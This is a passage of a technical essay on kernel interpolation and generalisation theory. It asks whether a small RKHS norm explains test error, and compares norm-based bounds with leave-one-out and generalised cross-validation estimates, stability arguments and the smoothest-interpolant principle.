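The squared norm therefore grows like n² ln n, while the Gaussian approximation predicts n². With the actual norm and k = cn, the bound grows like ln n, even though the test error tends to 5σ²/3. For this kernel, a few very close pairs of inputs make the bound slowly diverge, whereas it levels off under the Gaussian model.

In two or more dimensions, the typical spacing between data points controls the norm of the Laplace kernel's interpolant, as in Buchholz's proof, so the squared norm grows no faster than n^(1 + 1/d), up to constants. The remaining variance divided by n shrinks as n^-(1 + 1/d). The main term of the bound therefore stays finite for the actual kernel, but the Gaussian theorem doesn't prove that this term bounds the kernel's test error.

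## Does a small norm explain good generalisation?

A small norm partly explains good generalisation. For a fixed kernel and number of examples, interpolators with smaller norms tend to predict better, and theorems for linear models with Gaussian features support this. The norm is much less reliable for comparing different kernels or sample sizes. Other quantities computed from the same training data usually estimate test error far more accurately.

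### Test error plotted against the norm

When we add features to a least-squares model, its test error often falls, climbs to a sharp peak where the number of features p reaches the number of training examples n, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted the test error against the squared norm of the fitted weights instead of against p in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, later retitled *The φ Curve*.

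Their main example is random-feature regression with n = 100 examples, noise variance σ² = 0.01 and eigenvalues that decay like i^(−1.5). They derived formulas for the norm and the test error from random matrix theory, and their simulations matched the formulas closely. For the minimum-norm interpolant with p > n, the formulas give

excess risk = κN − c,

where N is the expected squared norm and κ is the implicit ridge penalty from the spectral formula. Both κ and c depend on n but not on p. Adding features beyond n reduces the norm, so the second descent runs back down a straight line, and double descent disappears.

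The formulas also give the part of the excess risk that comes from fitting noise:

| Features p | Squared norm from noise, in units of σ²/κ | Excess risk from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 1.0σ² |
| 75 | 1.9 | 3.0σ² |
| 90 | 7.7 | 9.0σ² |
| 110 | 11 | 10.5σ² |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.5σ² |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.6σ² |
| infinite | 1.0 | 0.5σ² |

The norm alone doesn't determine the error. The squared norm is about the same with 75 features as with 200, but the excess risk is twice as large with 75. Each norm value in this range occurs at one model size below p = n and one above, and the larger model predicts better. But the smaller model doesn't fit the training data exactly, so the comparison is consistent with the view that a low norm and zero training error matter together.

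Wang and colleagues prefer the norm to the effective number of parameters, which ignores the labels and still produces double descent, but they don't claim that the norm is the best measure of a model's capacity. In an experiment with small neural networks on 4,000 MNIST digits with 20% label noise, the result depended on the norm they used. The sum of squared weights kept growing with network size, so double descent remained. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every path through the network, behaved much like the norm in the random-feature model.

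### When a smaller norm is worse

The straight-line relation holds for a fixed sample size n. If n changes, the interpolant with the smaller norm can have the larger error. Wang and colleagues derived the exact relation for linear regression with d equally strong features. The next table applies it to d = 500, ‖w\*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1. It also lists the main term of the bound for low-norm interpolators, which is the squared norm times Tr(Σ)/n.

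| Examples n | Squared norm | Main term of the bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 2 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| 342 | 9 | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| 458 | 20 | 21.9 | 12.7 |

With 89 examples, the interpolant has a small norm because it recovers only 18% of the signal. Its test error is 9.4, not much better than the 11 from predicting zero. With 342 examples, the norm is larger but the test error is a third lower. The bound is correct in all three cases, but it ranks the first two in the wrong order.

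A larger norm can also be a good sign when a model has too few features. In the main example, with very little ridge penalty, Wang and colleagues found that the error falls in proportion to N⁻⁴ if p grows more slowly than about n^0.45. Most of the error then comes from signal that the model can't represent, and a larger norm means the model has captured more of this signal.

### Leaving out one example

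We can also estimate the test error from the kernel matrix and the labels. Remove example i, fit the minimum-norm interpolant f₋ᵢ to the rest, and compare its prediction at xᵢ with the label yᵢ. Averaging the squared errors over all i gives the leave-one-out estimate. This doesn't require n separate fits, because

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = αᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

where α = K⁻¹y are the coefficients of the fit to all the data. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) gives a closed form of this kind for kernel methods with squared loss.

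In the two-point example with similarity 0.5, both diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are 4/3. The leave-one-out errors are 0.5 for the labels (1, 1) and 1.5 in size for the labels (1, −1), so the estimate rises from 0.25 when the labels agree to 2.25 when they disagree. This is a ninefold increase, whereas the squared norm only triples.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each diagonal entry with the average. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, credit it to work by Craven and Wahba and by Golub and colleagues in the late 1970s. For ridge regression, the estimate is

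training error / (1 − Tr(S)/n)²,

where S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹ is the matrix that turns the labels into fitted values. As λ goes to zero, the numerator and the denominator both shrink like λ², and their ratio tends to

n · yᵀK⁻²y / (Tr K⁻¹)².

*Overparameterized random feature regression with nearly orthogonal data* (2022) points out that the kernel alignment risk estimator, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues proposed in 2020, is the same quantity under another name.

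When the labels are written in terms of the eigenvectors of K, the squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y divides each squared component by the corresponding eigenvalue, while yᵀK⁻²y divides it by the square of that eigenvalue. More importantly, dividing by (Tr K⁻¹)² corrects for how hard it is to fit labels of any kind with the kernel. The norm-based bound corrects with Tr K instead, which the largest eigenvalues dominate.

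The difference is large when the labels are pure noise:

| Kernel matrix | Norm term, yᵀK⁻¹y · Tr K/n² | Generalised cross-validation | Test error for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| a multiple of the identity | σ² | σ² | σ² |
| Gaussian features, μᵢ = i^(−2) | 0.67σ²n | 2σ² | 2σ² |
| Laplace kernel, random inputs on an interval | grows like n ln n | grows like n/(ln n)² | 5σ²/3 |

In the second row, the norm term grows without limit, while cross-validation estimates the test error correctly. Under the Gaussian approximation, Tr K⁻¹ is close to 1/κ, and the cross-validation estimate reproduces the spectral formula for the test error without requiring the kernel eigenvalues.

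Cross-validation fails in the last row because the closest pair of inputs is about 1/n² apart, so its two coefficients are of order n² and their squares dominate yᵀK⁻²y. The leave-one-out estimate divides each coefficient by the matching diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which is just as large, and gives the correct 5σ²/3. Adding a fixed constant to the diagonal of K also avoids the problem, because it limits the size of the coefficients.

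### How far can we trust the estimates?

Proofs that generalised cross-validation is accurate need assumptions that exclude cases like the last row. Jacot and colleagues assumed that the errors depend on the features only through their means and covariances, as they would for Gaussian features. Alexander Wei, Wei Hu and Jacob Steinhardt proved in 2022 that the estimate is accurate whenever the data satisfy a local random matrix law, which roughly requires the sample covariance matrix to behave predictably even at a fine scale. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, gave explicit error bounds at finite n that hold simultaneously for all ridge penalties from zero up to a power of n. Their result assumes an abstract condition on the features that has to be checked for each kernel.

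The estimate has worked better on real data than these assumptions might suggest. Jacot and colleagues found that it closely matched the measured error on MNIST and on the Higgs dataset of simulated particle collisions. Wei and colleagues tested kernels derived from large neural networks on image datasets such as CIFAR-100. Generalised cross-validation predicted the test error accurately, while most of the theoretical formulas they tried failed to reproduce even the qualitative pattern.

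Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, object that the Gaussian assumption is probably false in practice. They also argue, against Jacot and colleagues, that training error has very little power to predict test error, because any full-rank kernel matrix can fit any labels. Their argument holds for the training error alone, but the estimator divides that error by a factor that shrinks at the same rate. In the two-point example with λ = 0.0025, the training errors are about 0.00001 for equal labels and 0.0001 for opposite ones, but the estimates are 0.25 and 2.24, almost the same as without a penalty.

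Experiments by Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence in favour of the norm. They constructed labels aligned with a single eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and the test error rose as they moved from the leading eigenvectors to the trailing ones. Labels aligned with trailing eigenvectors also take a larger norm to fit, so the norm rises with the error. The norm works best in comparisons like this one, where the kernel and the inputs stay fixed and only the labels change.

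### Why an accurate estimate is not a guarantee

For any distribution, the leave-one-out estimate is an unbiased estimate of the expected test error of the method trained on n − 1 examples. But it can be far off on every dataset. Suppose the labels are coin flips, 0 or 1, and a rule predicts 1 if the training labels have an odd sum and 0 if they have an even sum. Its true error rate is 50%. If the full set of labels has an even sum, the rule predicts every left-out label correctly, and if the sum is odd, it gets every one wrong. The estimate is therefore 0% or 100%, each half the time.

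No sensible kernel method behaves like this, but proving it requires either an assumption about the data or an argument that the method is stable. The basic norm-based bound requires neither when the loss is bounded, and it also applies to interpolants other than the one we fitted.

If we only want a guarantee for one fitted model, held-out data are simpler to use than either approach. With 2,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 2.7 percentage points above the measured one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a list of practical uses for generalisation theory that separates error guarantees from insights that help with choosing a model. Norm-based bounds are hard to justify for certifying interpolators, and are mostly useful for explaining why interpolators predict well.

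### Norm and stability

The minimum norm has a direct link to leave-one-out error. Liang and Recht's identity for the latest example applies to any example, since we can always put that one last:

(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))² = sᵢ² · (‖f‖² − ‖f₋ᵢ‖²).

Here sᵢ² = 1/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the squared distance from k(·, xᵢ) to the span of the functions k(·, xⱼ) at the other training points. In expectation, the test error is the average of the product of sᵢ² and the increase in squared norm from adding one more example. The error therefore depends on how fast the norm grows with n, and the size of the norm doesn't appear on its own.

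For pure noise, this gives a quick estimate of the test error. The expected squared norm is σ²·Tr K⁻¹. If it grows like n^b, one more example adds about b/n of the total. If the distances sᵢ² are all close to n/Tr K⁻¹, the product is

(b/n) · σ²·Tr K⁻¹ · n/Tr K⁻¹ = bσ².

In the junk-features model, the squared norm grows like n, so b = 1 and the test error is σ². For Gaussian features with eigenvalues i^(−a), the squared norm grows like nᵃ, so b = a and the test error again has the tempered limit aσ².

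In 2020, Akshay Rangamani, Lorenzo Rosasco and Tomaso Poggio argued for minimum-norm solutions on the basis of stability, meaning how little the fit changes when we remove one example. They proved that, among interpolating kernel machines, the minimum-norm solution minimises an upper bound on this change. The bound depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

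To see why, suppose gradient descent starts from some function v instead of zero. The final interpolant keeps the part of v that is orthogonal to the training functions. Removing example i then changes the fit by

(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))/sᵢ − ⟨uᵢ, v⟩

times uᵢ, where uᵢ is the unit function in the direction that only example i contributes. The size of this change is at most |yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)|/sᵢ + ‖v‖, and v = 0 makes that limit as small as possible.

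A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller change. If the labels are noiseless and the starting point v is the true function, removing an example doesn't change the interpolant reached from v, but it does change the minimum-norm interpolant. So the minimum norm is a safe choice when we know nothing about the target, but a good starting point can do better.

The condition number can also be misleading. In the junk-features example with n = 10,000 and τ = 100, the largest eigenvalues of K are about 10,100 and the rest are about 100, so the condition number is about 101 even though the interpolant is close to optimal. Nor can an interpolator of noisy labels be stable in the sense that removing a training point barely changes the prediction there. Removing (xᵢ, yᵢ) changes the prediction at xᵢ from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), and the average squared change is at least σ².

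### Is the smoothest interpolant the best one?

Belkin's proposed guiding principle for learning without uniform convergence is to choose the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, "according to some notion of functional smoothness". He calls this principle a very pure form of Occam's razor. Kernel interpolation follows it exactly, with the RKHS norm as the measure of smoothness.

The principle gives a simple account of the second descent. If we add features to a model that already fits the data, every old interpolant remains available, so the smallest norm cannot rise. Belkin illustrates this with random Fourier features on a subset of MNIST. The norm of the fit and the test error both peak when the model can just interpolate, and the norm then falls towards that of the Gaussian-kernel interpolant. He adds that the chosen norm must be the right inductive bias, meaning the right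 preference among functions that fit equally well, and accepts that nobody has a conclusive method for finding it.

Interpolators that don't minimise a norm can also predict well. One of Belkin's examples is a rule that averages the labels of the k nearest training inputs with weights 1/‖x − xᵢ‖^α. The weight on a label becomes infinite as x approaches its training input, so the rule reproduces every label, including the noise. With suitable k and α, the rule is consistent in a fixed dimension, unlike the Laplace kernel's minimum-norm interpolant.

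The theorem by Karhadkar and colleagues implies that, for moderately smooth Sobolev norms, the norm of a consistent interpolant must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of the minimum norm among interpolants. In these spaces, with noisy labels and enough data, the interpolants that generalise best are much rougher than the smoothest one, because they confine the noise to narrow spikes.

We could choose a different norm, such as that of a kernel with a narrow spike, under which the spiky function counts as smooth. The principle allows this, but then the choice of norm provides most of the explanation.

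### Low norm together with zero training error

In work on interpolators with Zhou and Sutherland, Nathan Srebro claims more specifically that a low norm and an exact fit are together enough for good predictions, whichever algorithm found the function. Sterkenburg and colleagues trace this idea to a 2015 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, who suggested that neural network training implicitly favours low-norm models and that this controls their capacity.

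This claim is easier to test than Belkin's principle because it covers functions that no algorithm would normally return. It holds in the junk-features model, where an interpolator with a norm 29% above the minimum has a test error of at most about 1.65σ² in the limit.

A small norm does not explain good generalisation in the classification problem that Glasgow and colleagues studied, where memorising the noise takes less norm than learning the signal. To give every training example a margin of at least 1, the misleading classifier needs a norm only about 29% larger than the good one does. How small the norm must be therefore depends on the distribution, and a low norm with zero training error is not generally enough to cause good generalisation.

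### Can a theorem link one function's simplicity to its error?

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that accounts like Belkin's are incomplete. The classical theory guarantees a small generalisation gap for a class of low capacity, even if every function in the class is complicated. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension, although they have only one parameter. In the newer accounts, a single function counts as simple because its norm is low. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to generalisation, and they argue that calling it "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about which functions are good.

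Ebtekar and colleagues argue, in part, that the simplicity of a single function depends on how we describe it. Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around after 18. The functions x and x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 both pass through the points (4, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 11), but at x = 0 the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 361 members. The second belongs to the class of functions that start with x³ − 4x², which also has 361 members. The counting bound treats the two classes identically, so the preference for straight lines must come from something other than the bound.

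The same is true of kernels. Take any function g with values ±1 and any kernel with k(x, x) = 1, and define

k′(x, z) = (k(x, z) + 100·g(x)g(z)) / 101.

This is a valid kernel with k′(x, x) = 1, and g has norm at most 1.005 in its RKHS. No function with values ±1 can have a norm below 1, so g is now almost as simple as possible, however irregular it looks. The norm-based bound remains valid if we choose g before seeing the data, but not if we build g from the training labels.

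Norm-based bounds are the obvious objection to the claim that no theorem exists. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds use the norm to pick out a class and then apply uniform convergence to it, and that they are typically vacuous for interpolators.

They are right that the proof goes through classes of functions. But once we fix the kernel, the result is an inequality that holds for every function in the RKHS, and its right-hand side depends on that function's own norm. In that sense it is a theorem about single functions. The bounds are also informative for functions that fit noiseless labels exactly, when the norm stays small.

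Liang and Recht's upper bound on the error rate, the expected value of ‖f‖²/n, is a clearer counterexample because it doesn't involve a function class. Label noise weakens the bound considerably. Each new example adds at least the variance of its label to the expected squared norm, so if noise flips 10% of labels, the bound can't fall below 0.36.

The theorem for low-norm interpolators handles noise much better. It needs Gaussian features, a strong assumption about the data, but doesn't assume the true function is simple. If fitting the signal takes a large norm, the interpolant's norm is large too, and so is the bound. A large norm can therefore indicate a bad choice of kernel, which an interpolator's training error can't do because it is always zero. Sterkenburg and colleagues value the classical theory partly because it lets us see when a model class is bad, and this theorem has the same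 advantage.

Explaining why the fitted norm is small requires a further assumption. To predict this before fitting, the proof of consistency requires ‖w\*‖² times the variance of the weak features to be small compared with n, which amounts to assuming that the kernel suits the target. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify assumptions of this kind. The world may be simple, people may collect data in ways that produce simple patterns, or a particular domain such as images may have the right structure. They find the first too strong to accept in general and regard the last as something of a retreat, because it gives up on a universal principle.

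Their claim that no theorem exists is therefore too broad, but it is nearly correct for the case that started the debate. For the Laplace and Gaussian kernels with noisy labels and a fixed input dimension, no known theorem uses an interpolant's norm to give a nearly exact bound on its test error.
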